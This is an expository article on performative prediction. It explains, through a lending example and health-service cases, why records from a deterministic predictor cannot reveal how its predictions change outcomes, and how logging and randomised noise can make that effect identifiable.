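# How a predictor can identify the effect of its own decisions on outcomes

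## Predictions that change what they predict

A performative prediction is a prediction that influences the outcome it concerns. Credit is the usual example. A lender collects facts about each applicant, called features and written X, such as income, existing debts and past payments. A model uses these features to estimate the applicant's risk of default, and the lender sets the interest rate based on this prediction, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"). The outcome Y is whether the borrower eventually repays or defaults. A higher predicted risk leads to a higher interest rate and so to larger monthly payments, which make default more likely.

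Suppose an applicant would default with probability 10% on a loan at 6% interest, and with probability 16% on the same loan at 14%. If the model gives her a high risk score, she gets the 14% loan, and the lender eventually finds that people like her default 16% of the time. Six of those 16 percentage points come from the higher interest rate the lender charged because of the score. They are the performative effect, meaning the difference that issuing one prediction rather than another makes to outcomes. The lender never observes the 10% default rate, so its records may look the same whether the effect is six points or zero.

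The predictor is the model and, by extension, the lender that runs it. Deployment means putting the model into use, so that people can respond to it. The size of the gap matters most when the lender is considering deploying a new predictor. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) points out that a predictor that rated the same applicants as safer would give them cheaper loans, and some people who used to look risky would then repay. Default rates under the old predictor would therefore be a bad guide to default rates under the new one.

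The lender's score is self-fulfilling, since it pushes the outcome towards the prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a medical case in which a model assigns a patient a high probability of dying, the clinicians switch from life-saving treatment to supportive care, and the patient dies. Other predictions are self-negating. US school districts use early warning systems that estimate each pupil's chance of graduating, so that staff can direct help to the pupils with the lowest estimates. If the help works, those pupils graduate, and the predictor looks wrong about the pupils for whom it was most useful. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) describes this as a tension between forecasting outcomes and steering them. Accuracy after deployment is therefore weak evidence of a predictor's quality, because self-fulfilling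 predictions can make it look better than it is and self-negating ones can make it look worse.

### Where the idea came from

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would prompt activity that changed the outcome. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that a published forecast can still come true if outcomes respond to it continuously. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts both arguments. The popular name for a prediction that makes itself true came from sociology. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a solvent bank that fails because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent, and notes that predictions of the return of Halley's comet don't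 affect its orbit. A footnote mentions the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that prevents itself from coming true.

Sociologists of finance borrowed the word "performative" from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances that do something instead of reporting something, such as "I apologize". MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, argued that financial economics altered the markets it studied. *Constructing a market, performing theory*, a history of the Chicago Board Options Exchange, argues that the theory of option prices fitted the data because traders used it and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate. Not every historian of economics accepts this. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, examine cases where using a model creates market behaviour that contradicts the model's assumptions, and begin a typology of them. MacKenzie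 also distinguished a weak sense of performativity, in which people in the market merely use a theory, from a stronger sense in which their use of it has an effect. Likewise, a bank's reliance on a score does not by itself show that the score changes who defaults.

Machine learning researchers took up this problem later than economists did. The standard theory in machine learning assumes that predictions don't change the population they describe. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption. The economists' theory dealt with one central forecast about the aggregate economy, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain. A lender's predictor instead makes a separate prediction for each person, based on that person's features, and both the features and the outcomes can change in response.

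### The distribution map and performative risk

Supervised learning fits a model to examples with known outcomes. The usual assumption is that these examples, pairs of features and outcomes, come from a single fixed distribution D. A predictor with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts) gives a person with features x the prediction f_θ(x). Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed D with a function D(θ), the distribution map, which assigns to each predictor the distribution of features and outcomes that appears once that predictor is in use. If nobody responds to predictions, D(θ) is the same for every θ, and the ordinary theory applies.

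The natural way to judge a predictor is then by its performative risk, its expected loss on the data that it induces itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z = (X, Y) comes from D(θ).

Here ℓ is the loss, for instance the squared gap between prediction and outcome, and E is the average. The parameters θ enter twice, because the predictor both makes the predictions and shapes the population on which somebody will later score them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner pull the two roles apart. Let φ be the predictor now in use and θ a candidate to replace it, and write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of θ on a distribution D. Then

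PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The lender can estimate Risk(θ, D(φ)) from its files by running the candidate on last year's applicants and comparing its predictions with what happened. The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by the candidate's influence on applicants. Last year's files contain no data on that influence because it has not happened yet.

A toy example from Perdomo and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. Each coin has a feature X, equal to +1 or −1. The predictor puts the chance of heads at ½ + θX, while the true chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the direct influence of the feature and ε is the strength of the performative effect. If μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and the predictor gives every coin a chance of ½ (θ = 0), coins with X = +1 land heads 70% of the time. An analyst who fits those data will choose θ = 0.2 and predict 70% for these coins. Once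 that predictor is in use, the frequency rises to 74%, so the prediction is four points too low even though it matched the earlier data perfectly.

Under squared loss, performative risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which is one third here. That predictor predicts an 83% chance of heads for coins that then land heads about 77% of the time. Exaggerating lowers the risk because it pushes outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. It is doubtful whether a lender should want this. In any case, finding this θ requires knowing ε, and the data from θ = 0 contain no information about ε.

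The distribution map is a simplification because it depends only on the deployed predictor. Deploying the same predictor in two different years must therefore produce the same distribution, and the map doesn't specify how long people take to respond. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that traffic may settle within hours of a change in route recommendations, while loan applicants may need years to learn how a new model treats them. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish shifts in the data that come from the predictor from shifts with outside causes, such as an ageing population in the case of a hospital. A rise in loan defaults in the years after deployment could come from the predictor or from a recession.

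### Setting a prediction and observing one

D(θ) describes whole predictors and whole populations. It is often more convenient for the lender to ask about one kind of applicant and one score, which requires some notation from causal inference.

People with high risk scores default more often than people with low ones, partly because lenders charge them higher interest rates and partly because the low incomes and missed payments behind their scores would have led to more defaults at any rate. Observing a high score therefore also tells us about the applicant's financial troubles. An intervention instead assigns the high score by hand and leaves the applicant otherwise exactly as she was. It is written do(Ŷ = ŷ), where ŷ is the assigned score.

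Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe the process with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the one directly affects the other. Theirs has three arrows:

- X → Ŷ, because the predictor computes the score from the features;
- Ŷ → Y, because the score sets the interest rate and the rate affects repayment;
- X → Y, because income and debts affect repayment whatever the score.

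Ordinary supervised learning leaves out the arrow from Ŷ to Y. An intervention on Ŷ removes the arrow from X to Ŷ, since the features no longer decide the score, and keeps the other two. The quantity that the lender wants is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

M(x, ŷ) is what the average outcome would be among people with features x if the predictor gave them all the score ŷ, regardless of the score it would normally give. If Y is 1 for default and 0 for repayment, M is the probability of default. For the applicant in the invented example, M is 0.16 at the high score and 0.10 at the low one, and the performative effect is the difference, 0.06.

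M is useful because it stays the same when the lender changes predictors. Someone who knew M could calculate the default rate under an undeployed predictor f_new without making any new loans. They would compute f_new(x) for each applicant and average the values of M(x, f_new(x)).

The graph offers this convenience only under three nontrivial assumptions. The mix of features among applicants must stay the same whichever predictor is running. The predictor must affect outcomes only through the score, so that a given score has the same effect whichever model produced it. And each person's outcome must depend only on that person's own score. The last assumption fails when one person's prediction affects another person's outcome, which is called interference. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that this can happen with the early warning systems in schools, because resources are finite and help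 for one pupil can mean less help for another. Navigation apps are a more extreme example, since a driver's travel time depends heavily on where the app has sent all the other drivers.

### Changed outcomes and changed features

A lender's predictor can change the data in two ways. One is through the interest rate, which affects whether people repay. The other is through customers who learn that a model is used to assess them and change the behavior it takes as input, such as their payment patterns. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe both effects for the same bank, and each requires different evidence.

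Kim and Perdomo use the term outcome performativity for cases where a prediction changes only the outcome. A pupil's early warning score may affect whether she graduates, but it cannot change her earlier test results. In statistical terms, the distribution of the features X stays the same while the distribution of the outcome Y given X changes. Strategic classification is the study of the opposite case, in which people change their features to get a better decision and the relation between features and outcomes is assumed to stay the same. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that learns that a model of student success uses the number of books at home, and so buys more books. The purchase changes X but may not change Y.

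The function M covers changed outcomes but not changed features. Someone who rearranges her finances to suit a scoring rule is responding to the rule, or to what she believes about it, before she receives any score. Her response therefore belongs in D(θ), which can include changes in both features and outcomes. A lender can see changed features as soon as new applications arrive, but it may wait years to learn whether those applicants default any less.

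Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the interest-rate effect the easier of the two to repair, since the bank could predict default conditional on the rate it charges. This seems a little optimistic, because the bank can learn how default depends on the rate only if it has charged similar applicants different rates. It has not done so if the score alone sets the rate.

### Existence, size and untried predictors

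Someone who asks about a predictor's effect on outcomes may want to know whether it has one, how large it is, or what effect a different predictor would have. These questions need different amounts of evidence, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The least demanding question is whether a prediction has any effect on the outcome. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, frames it as a counterfactual. Suppose a teacher believes that a student is gifted and teaches her accordingly, and the student does well. The belief helped to produce this result if the student would have done worse had the teacher thought her mediocre; otherwise, it only reflected the facts. Biggs stresses that these cases are hard to tell apart, because the belief matches the result in both, and the people involved naturally assume that the belief was accurate all along. A lender that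 sees high default rates among its high-risk customers has the same problem. It needs to know whether M(x, ŷ) varies with ŷ for anybody, and one well-established difference in M between two scores is enough to show that it does.

To state the size of the effect, we need to specify the comparison more exactly. The effect of a high score instead of a low one is M(x, high) − M(x, low), and it can differ between applicants. A household with large savings may pay 14% without noticing, while the extra payment determines whether a household with none repays. Effects can also differ in sign, for example if a high score drove some borrowers into default and frightened others into paying early. The average effect could then be near zero even though the score strongly affects many borrowers.

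Predicting the effects of an untried predictor is harder still. It requires the value of M at every pair (x, f_new(x)), including pairings of applicant and score that have never occurred. A lender that has measured the effect of moving borderline applicants from 6% to 14% does not necessarily know how 25% would affect them, or how 14% would affect applicants who have always borrowed at 6%. If applicants also adjust their features, even complete knowledge of M would not be enough.

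A realised response is what people did after a deployment, while an anticipated response is what the predictor infers or assumes, before deployment, that they would do. Choosing between candidates requires an anticipated response to each of them, because the choice comes before deployment. The lender's data, however, contain only realised responses to the predictors it has already run. In general, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, such data carry no information about how any other model would perform after deployment.

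The lender could in principle deploy every candidate predictor and record what happens. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the record would cover only the predictors someone had tried, and that collecting it could be very expensive or even unethical. They know of no work that has assembled a real-world distribution map this way. Most experiments in the field start from a real dataset and add a simulated response.

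An anticipated response must therefore be inferred instead from variation in the scores that people have already received, or from a behavioural model, which is an explicit account of how people choose their response. Both methods require assumptions to extrapolate from recorded responses to ones not yet observed, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues warn that the conclusions become less robust the more the new predictor's scores differ from the old one's.

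## Why a predictor's ordinary records do not reveal its effect

A lender's ordinary files contain each applicant's features and, some years later, whether she repaid. Some lenders also keep each applicant's score. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that without the scores, a model that predicts outcomes from features becomes inaccurate when the lender changes its predictor. They also proved that even when the file includes the scores, the scores' effect on repayment usually remains unknown, because the predictor computed every score from the features in the same file.

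A small invented example is enough to see both problems. Let x measure an applicant's financial strain, on a scale where the average is 0 and the average of x² is 1. Let Y be how far she falls behind on her payments, in thousands of dollars above or below the average borrower, and let ŷ be the lender's prediction of Y. Suppose the truth is

Y = 0.3x + 0.5ŷ.

The 0.3 is the direct effect of strain. The 0.5 is the performative effect of raising the prediction by one unit, which leads the lender to charge a higher interest rate. Nobody at the lender knows either number. The predictor in use is ŷ = 0.8x, so the outcomes in the files follow

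Y = 0.3x + 0.5(0.8x) = 0.7x.

An applicant with x = 1 ends up $700 further behind than the average borrower, $300 because of her strain and $400 because of the interest rate, but the files contain only the total. Adding random noise to Y would make these numbers less precise without changing the argument.

### Files without the predictions

Suppose first that the lender kept x and Y but threw the predictions away. An analyst who fits Y to x gets 0.7x, a perfect fit. The lender then switches to the predictor ŷ = 0.2x and so charges strained applicants much less extra interest. Outcomes become 0.3x + 0.5(0.2x) = 0.4x, but the analyst's model still forecasts 0.7x. The forecast is off by 0.3x, which gives a mean squared error of 0.09.

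The analyst never estimated the effect of strain alone. When a predictor f is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same prediction for the same features, a regression of Y on X estimates M(x, f(x)). This is the average outcome for people with features x at the one prediction that f gives them. The estimate therefore depends on the old predictor. Machine learning researchers use the term concept shift for a change in the relation between features and outcomes. They usually mean changes caused by the outside world, but here the lender caused the shift.

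Mendler-Dünner and colleagues worked out how large the resulting error must be. They assume that Y = g₁(x) + αŷ, where g₁ can be any function of the features and α is the strength of the performative effect, the same for everybody. Let f_θ be the predictor in use when the lender collected its data, and f_φ its replacement. Take the model of Y from X that fits the old data best, and assume that the analyst's class of models is rich enough to fit them exactly. Write Δ for the extra loss that this model suffers once f_φ replaces f_θ. Then

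(μ/2) α² d² ≤ Δ ≤ (γ/2) α² d², where d² = E[(f_θ(x) − f_φ(x))²].

Here d² is the average squared gap between the two predictors' predictions. The constants μ and γ describe how sharply the loss function curves. A forecast that misses by t has a loss of at least (μ/2)t² and at most (γ/2)t² (the loss function is then called μ-strongly convex and γ-smooth). With squared loss, a miss of t has a loss of exactly t², so μ and γ both equal 2, the two bounds are equal, and Δ = α²d². In the example, α² is 0.25 and the predictors differ by 0.6x, so d² is 0.36 and Δ is 0.09, as found above.

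Switching predictors shifts each person's outcome by α times the change in her prediction, and a model that uses only x cannot account for this shift. Its error for each person is therefore α(f_θ(x) − f_φ(x)). Applying the bounds on the loss function to this error completes the proof.

Neither more data nor a better fit can reduce the lower bound. The extra loss is zero only if α is zero or the two predictors agree on everybody. The lender can compute d² before it deploys anything by running both predictors on its current applicants. It can also keep d² small. A change from 0.8x to 0.5x, half the distance, would add only 0.0225 to the loss, a quarter as much. But the lender can't use d² to forecast its losses without α, which it doesn't know.

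Health services face the same problem when they update a risk score. SPARRA estimates each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year, and Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for almost the entire population. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes how its fourth version was built from the records of about 4.8 million people. Those records date from 2013 to 2018, when family doctors could already look up their patients' scores from version 3. Suppose some risk factor produced high version 3 scores, and doctors responded by following those patients more closely. Fewer of them would then have needed emergency admission, and the factor would look less dangerous in the data for version 4. If version 4 simply replaced version 3, the same patients would get lower scores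 and might lose the care that had kept them out of hospital.

Liley and colleagues suggest showing doctors whichever of the two scores is higher. This guards against underestimating a patient's risk but makes the scores slightly less accurate, and it doesn't measure how much version 3 changed admissions. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) uses the term *naive updating* for refitting a score on data that an earlier score has already shaped. This is harmless where doctors use the score only for prognosis and nobody acts on it. According to *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022), refitting only on patients who received a score but no treatment is not enough, and the health service has to create an untouched group deliberately. One reason is that doctors choose whom to treat, so the patients they leave untreated are not a fair sample of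 the rest.

### Files with the predictions

Even if the lender kept the predictions, comparing people who received high and low predictions would not isolate the effect of the predictions, because the two groups also differ in their features. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) add in *Actions Have Consequences* that classifiers are meant to produce such a difference, so the comparison will often find performativity where there is none.

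Adjusting for the features by fitting Y = ax + bŷ does not identify the prediction's effect. The lender computed every prediction in the file as 0.8x, so any pair of coefficients with a + 0.8b = 0.7 fits every row perfectly. There are infinitely many such pairs, and they imply different outcomes under the new predictor ŷ = 0.2x.

| Direct effect of x (a) | Effect of the prediction (b) | Outcome under ŷ = 0.8x | Forecast under ŷ = 0.2x |
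|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7x | 0.4x |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7x | 0.7x |
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.7x | 0.175x |

The top row gives the true values. In the middle row, predictions have no effect, and borrowers fall behind only because of financial strain. In the bottom row, strain does no harm by itself, and borrowers fall behind only because of the interest rate. The records do not determine even the sign of the effect, because the pair (1.1, −0.5) also fits them. That pair would describe borrowers who pay on time because a bad prediction frightens them, and its forecast under the new predictor is 1.0x. A million more records would not show which pair is correct, since they would all satisfy ŷ = 0.8x too.

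Geneticists face the same difficulty when they study how genes influence disease. They need to adjust for ancestry, but they calculate it from the same genome whose influence they want to measure. *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* (Puli, Perotte and Ranganath, 2021) analyses problems of this type, in which one variable is a function of another. In its simplest illustration, any two coefficients that add up to 2 fit the data equally well.

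### Identification and the hardness result

Causal effects that no amount of data could determine are said to lack identification. An effect is identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, fix it uniquely. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues define this precisely for M. Let A be the set of assumptions, for instance that all effects are linear. Then M is identifiable from data collected under a predictor f if the following holds for every function h(x, ŷ) that satisfies A:

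- if h agrees with M at every pair (x, ŷ) that occurs in the data,
- then h agrees with M at every possible pair (x, ŷ).

In the example, every pair (x, ŷ) that occurs lies on the line ŷ = 0.8x. The function h = 0.7x is linear, as assumed, and agrees with the truth everywhere on that line but nowhere else, so M is not identifiable.

Their second negative result, a proposition about hardness, generalises this. Suppose that f is deterministic, that outcomes really do depend on predictions, and that more than one prediction is possible. Then M is not identifiable from data collected under f, unless the analyst adds further assumptions. The proof constructs a rival to M:

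h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x)).

This function ignores the prediction it is given and uses the old predictor's instead. The two predictions are always the same in the old data, so h fits that data exactly as well as M. But because outcomes depend on predictions, each x has some other prediction ŷ′ that would lead to a different outcome. If a new predictor issued ŷ′, M would forecast the outcomes correctly and h would not. In the example, h is 0.7x, shown in the middle row of the table.

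A lender whose predictions have no effect on outcomes cannot prove this from its files, even though it does not meet the condition that outcomes depend on predictions. If the true coefficients were (0.7, 0), the pair (0.3, 0.5) would still fit the files perfectly. The lender therefore cannot tell from the files whether its predictions have an effect or how large that effect is.

The Scottish team's data would not have settled the question either, although it included version 3 scores for everyone in the study. Version 3 consists of regression formulas whose coefficients have not changed since 2012, so people with the same recorded history get the same score. Adding the score to the data therefore doesn't by itself separate the score's influence from the history's.

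### Overlap

These files lack overlap, which many statisticians call positivity: the condition that people with the same features receive different predictions with positive probability. The lender has only ever predicted 0.8 for applicants with x = 1, so it knows only how they fare with that prediction. If it had predicted 0.2 for some of them, their average outcome would have been 0.4 instead of 0.7. Dividing the 0.3 difference in outcomes by the 0.6 difference in predictions gives an effect of 0.5 per unit. Experiments that randomise the prediction create such cases on purpose.

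The lender can evaluate a particular replacement predictor without trying every prediction on every applicant. It needs only what Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call output overlap, which means that the old predictor must have had some chance of giving each prediction the new one would give to people with the same features. Data from a predictor that varied its output slightly could therefore support conclusions about slightly different predictors, but not about very different ones.

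Overlap can fail in two ways, and more data helps with only one of them. The first is a problem of identification. *Positivity* (2022), which deals with medical studies, gives the example of penicillin. Doctors avoid giving it to patients with a known allergy, so even a large sample of allergic patients would contain hardly any who had taken it. The second is a problem of estimation, where a group could receive the treatment but nobody from that group in a small sample happened to. This problem tends to disappear as the sample grows. A lender with a deterministic predictor has the first problem for every applicant, because applicants with the same inputs always receive the same prediction.

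An analyst can also see overlap where there is none. Suppose the predictor uses both financial strain and past missed payments, but the file contains only strain. Applicants with the same recorded strain will then have different scores because their missed payments differ. This looks like the variation the analyst needs, but missed payments affect repayment at any interest rate, so the analyst would mistake part of the effect of payment history for an effect of the score.

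Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, note that large industrial systems often use deterministic rules because random choices among a huge number of options are inefficient and risky. In the online advertising auctions that *Breaking Determinism* (2025) studies, the highest bidder always wins, so no other advertisement has any chance of appearing. Standard remedies for weak overlap include trimming, which drops people who have no comparable counterparts. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that such remedies typically change the population that the estimate describes. With a fully deterministic predictor, trimming would drop everyone, because no applicant has a counterpart with the same features and a different prediction.

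### Predicting from predictions

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues nevertheless propose a simple method for data that include the predictions, which they call predicting from predictions. The analyst fits a model of the outcome that takes the issued prediction as an input alongside the features:

ĥ = the function h in H that minimises E[(h(x, ŷ) − y)²].

H is the class of functions the analyst considers, such as linear functions or neural networks of a certain size. Fitting ĥ is an ordinary regression with one extra column. The analyst then uses ĥ in place of M to forecast outcomes under a new predictor.

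The regression recovers M if M is identifiable from the data given the assumptions A and the class H is correctly specified, meaning that it contains M and that every function in it satisfies A. The function with the smallest squared error is the average of Y among people with given x and ŷ. In the causal graph for this problem, nothing outside the recorded features influences both the prediction and the outcome, so the average observed at a pair (x, ŷ) is also the average that would result from setting the prediction to ŷ by hand. The regression therefore matches M at the pairs in the data, and because M is identifiable, it also matches M at the remaining pairs.

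The lender's example satisfies the condition on H, because both the truth and the model are linear. It fails on identification, because the regression has a line of solutions with zero error. Software may still return one of them, often the pair of coefficients with the smallest sum of squares. That pair is roughly (0.43, 0.34), which forecasts about 0.50x under the new predictor, where the truth is 0.40x. The usual test on held-out rows would not reveal the error, since those rows also come from the old predictor. In some simulations, adding the prediction as an input even made forecasts for a new predictor worse than leaving it out.

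The method's value depends almost entirely on how the data were generated. If the lender's predictions had varied among similar applicants, the same regression would have recovered 0.3 and 0.5. Some assumptions about the shape of M can also replace overlap, but the lender has to justify them with something other than its own records, which fit the alternatives equally well.

### How this differs from off-policy evaluation

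Companies that run websites have a well-developed way of judging an untried rule from old logs, called off-policy evaluation. A policy is a rule for choosing an action, such as which article to show a reader, and the reward might be a click. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, describe logs that contain the input, the system's choice, the user's response, and the probability p with which the system made that choice. This probability is the propensity. To estimate the average reward of a new policy π, the analyst reweights the old records:

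estimate = (1/n) Σ rᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ,

where rᵢ is the reward in record i, aᵢ the action, and π(aᵢ | xᵢ) the probability that the new policy would choose the same action. If the old policy showed sports articles to a certain kind of reader 10% of the time and the new one would always show them, each of those records counts ten times. The analyst needs no theory of why people click. The price is instability, because a few records with tiny propensities can dominate the total. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore cap the weights, which steadies the estimate but biases it.

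Even if one treated a lender's prediction as the action and repayment as the reward, overlap would still be necessary. A deterministic predictor issues its chosen prediction with probability 1, so the records contain no alternative predictions to reweight. Tanaka and colleagues give an example with three products, which a shop can rank in six ways. The old policy always shows the same ranking, and the new policy would show that ranking only 10% of the time. The old records get a weight of 0.1, and the weights for the other five rankings are undefined. The estimate therefore includes no reward from the other 90% of the new policy's choices, so it is too low.

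Tanaka and colleagues avoid this problem by using the randomness in customers' clicks. Even if every customer sees the same ranking, different people click on different products, and the analyst can weight records by the probability of a click. This gives an unbiased estimate if the analyst knows those probabilities, if every product that could be clicked under the new policy had some chance of being clicked under the old one, and if what people buy after clicking doesn't depend on the other products in the list. A lender seems to have no equivalent, because the interest rate affects every borrower directly, with no random click in between.

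Reweighting estimates one number, the average result of a new policy, and relies on correct propensities, whereas predicting from predictions estimates the whole function M and relies on a correct model of outcomes. Only predicting from predictions can go beyond overlap, by using assumptions about the shape of M. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the two methods also use logs for different purposes. Reweighting uses logged propensities to correct for old records containing too many of the actions the old policy took most often. A new predictor, however, changes how outcomes relate to features, and an analyst needs the logged predictions to foresee that change. A website normally logs its actions, but a lender may not think of its prediction as an action and so may not keep it.

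### What a useful log contains

The positive results of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues all depend on recorded predictions, and they found that standard machine learning datasets rarely include them. The situation had improved little by 2026, when Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset built to study outcome performativity. For a real case, they had to use existing records of where a fashion website had placed its recommendations.

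Logging a deterministic predictor's output is useful because the output can be recomputed later only if the features and the program have stayed exactly the same. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that chose content for websites including Microsoft's news portal MSN. Separate programs could update features such as a reader's browsing history, so the values an engineer later found might differ from those behind the original choice. If a predictor has any random component, recomputing its output will not recover the prediction a person actually received.

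For a lender, a useful log would have an entry for each application with the following fields:

- the features exactly as the predictor received them, and the time;
- the prediction, and the version of the predictor that issued it;
- the probability of issuing that prediction to that applicant, which is 1 for a deterministic predictor;
- the decision that followed, such as the interest rate, and whether a member of staff overrode the predictor;
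- the outcome and its date.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend recording the context, the action, the reward and the probability, which form the core of this list. They also warn that quick clicks on sensational headlines reach the log before slower signs of interest do, which can temporarily bias a system towards such headlines. To prevent this, they wait equally long before using each record. A lender could likewise compare all its loans at the same age, so that early defaults don't count for more than late ones.

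The field for the decision is easy to neglect. MSN's editors sometimes fixed an item in place because of breaking news, and according to Agarwal and colleagues, a typical system would record only the editors' choice and lose the algorithm's. Recording the algorithm's suggestion without the final decision is as bad. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue for treating predictions, final decisions and outcomes separately. They mention a large pilot study in which software suggested employment programmes for jobseekers and caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions. An analyst with only the suggestions and the outcomes could not tell whether the programmes were useless or nobody had followed the advice.

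Hospitals also need records of treatment because treatment prompted by a model's alerts can distort the model's measured accuracy. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose alerts lead clinicians to treat patients and so prevent the predicted harm. When the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the model's measured sensitivity (the share of true cases that it flags) was wrong by about 40%, although the model had not changed. Adding treatment to the model as another input would correct this only if treated and untreated patients were alike in every relevant respect that the other inputs leave out. Often they aren't, and treatment then becomes a sign of high risk in the fitted model, which makes the error larger.

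Ansari and colleagues instead multiply the treatment's effect on the patients who receive it by the share of patients treated, then subtract the result before deployment from the result after. If the treatment lowers recipients' risk of harm by 20 percentage points in both periods and the share treated rises from 10% to 30%, the model has prevented harm in 4% of patients. The calculation requires an estimate of the treatment's effect from another source, which itself assumes no hidden differences between treated and untreated patients. It also requires the treatment rate from before deployment, which a hospital won't have if it starts its log on the day of deployment.

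## Experiments that randomise the prediction

A lender can make its records informative by letting chance play a part in its predictions. In the invented example, outcomes follow Y = 0.3x + 0.5ŷ, and the records can't separate the two coefficients because every prediction equals 0.8x. Suppose the lender now adds a random amount η (eta), which averages zero, to each prediction and charges interest accordingly. Predictions become ŷ = 0.8x + η, and outcomes become

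Y = 0.3x + 0.5(0.8x + η) = 0.7x + 0.5η.

The lender generated η itself, so it can record η and fit Y to x and η. The coefficient on η is 0.5, the performative effect. The remaining 0.7x includes 0.4x from the ordinary prediction, which leaves 0.3x for the direct effect of financial strain. The rival explanation Y = 0.7x, in which predictions have no effect, no longer fits, because borrowers with the same strain but different noise have different outcomes.

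Random noise is unrelated to any fact about the applicant, recorded or not. The average outcome among people with features x who received the prediction ŷ is therefore M(x, ŷ), the average outcome if the lender gave that prediction to everyone with features x. Variation that came from facts missing from the file, such as past missed payments, would mislead the analyst.

### Which new predictors the data cover

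An experiment provides direct evidence only about the pairings of person and prediction that it produces. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues state output overlap formally for the predictor in use during data collection, f_θ, and a candidate to replace it, f_φ. For every x and every range S of predictions,

P[f_φ(x) ∈ S] > 0 implies P[f_θ(x) ∈ S] > 0.

The old predictor could have issued any prediction that the candidate would issue to the same person, so the data identify M at every pair (x, f_φ(x)), whatever the shape of M.

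A fully randomised predictor can issue any prediction to anybody, so it has output overlap with every candidate predictor. It is the best design for learning M, but during the experiment the lender's predictions carry no information about its applicants.

Adding noise to the ordinary prediction is a milder alternative. Some organisations already do this for differential privacy, a technique for releasing results without revealing much about any one person. The noise often comes from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero but can produce any value. Output overlap then holds for every candidate predictor, although the lender may need a very large sample to benefit. With a noise scale of 0.1, an applicant with x = 1 receives a prediction of 0.2 or less with probability ½e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 800. A lender with 8,000 such applicants would have roughly ten cases from which to judge the predictor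 ŷ = 0.2x.

Bounded noise never exceeds a fixed size, so it supports conclusions only about predictions close to the current ones. If the noise lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the candidate ŷ = 0.75x has overlap for everyone whose strain is between −2 and 2, because its predictions differ from the current ones by 0.05x. The candidate ŷ = 0.2x has overlap only for people whose strain is between about −0.17 and 0.17.

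Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested additive noise on US census data with simulated performative effects. With 200,000 records, even a small amount of noise allowed a regression on features and predictions to forecast outcomes under a very different predictor fitted to randomly shuffled labels. This worked largely because the true outcomes and the fitted model were both linear, so a slope measured over a narrow range of predictions was correct everywhere. In another simulation, with 5,000 records, the errors grew as the new predictor became less like the old one. The researchers therefore recommend changing a deployed predictor gradually.

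### Noise in a live predictor

Adding noise to measure a predictor's influence is an older idea than the theory of performative prediction. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues developed it for a search engine in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013). They imagine a classifier that has learned that "newsy" results attract many clicks. If the search engine features results the classifier rates as newsy, those results get more clicks and look newsier still. In a large system, many classifiers feed into one another, so engineers cannot list every way this might happen. It is also not always clear how the system should behave with a predictor switched off. Adding noise solves both problems, because today's noise can affect tomorrow's prediction only if the published prediction changed something in the world.

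In the simplest version, raising today's published prediction by one unit raises tomorrow's by β. The method has three steps:

1. Compute today's prediction, draw random noise ν (nu), and publish the sum.
2. Record the prediction that the model makes for the same item in the next period.
3. Estimate β as the covariance between the next prediction and ν, divided by the variance of ν.

The standard error of this estimate is about σ/(σ_ν√n), where σ is the natural spread of the next predictions, σ_ν is the spread of the added noise and n is the number of items. With σ = 0.5, σ_ν = 0.1 and 50,000 items, it is about 0.022. Halving the noise doubles the standard error, and offsetting that requires four times as many items. Wager and colleagues also show how to gain precision without more noise. Today's prediction is usually close to tomorrow's, so the analyst can first subtract the part of tomorrow's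 prediction that today's explains. If that part accounts for three quarters of the variance, the standard error halves.

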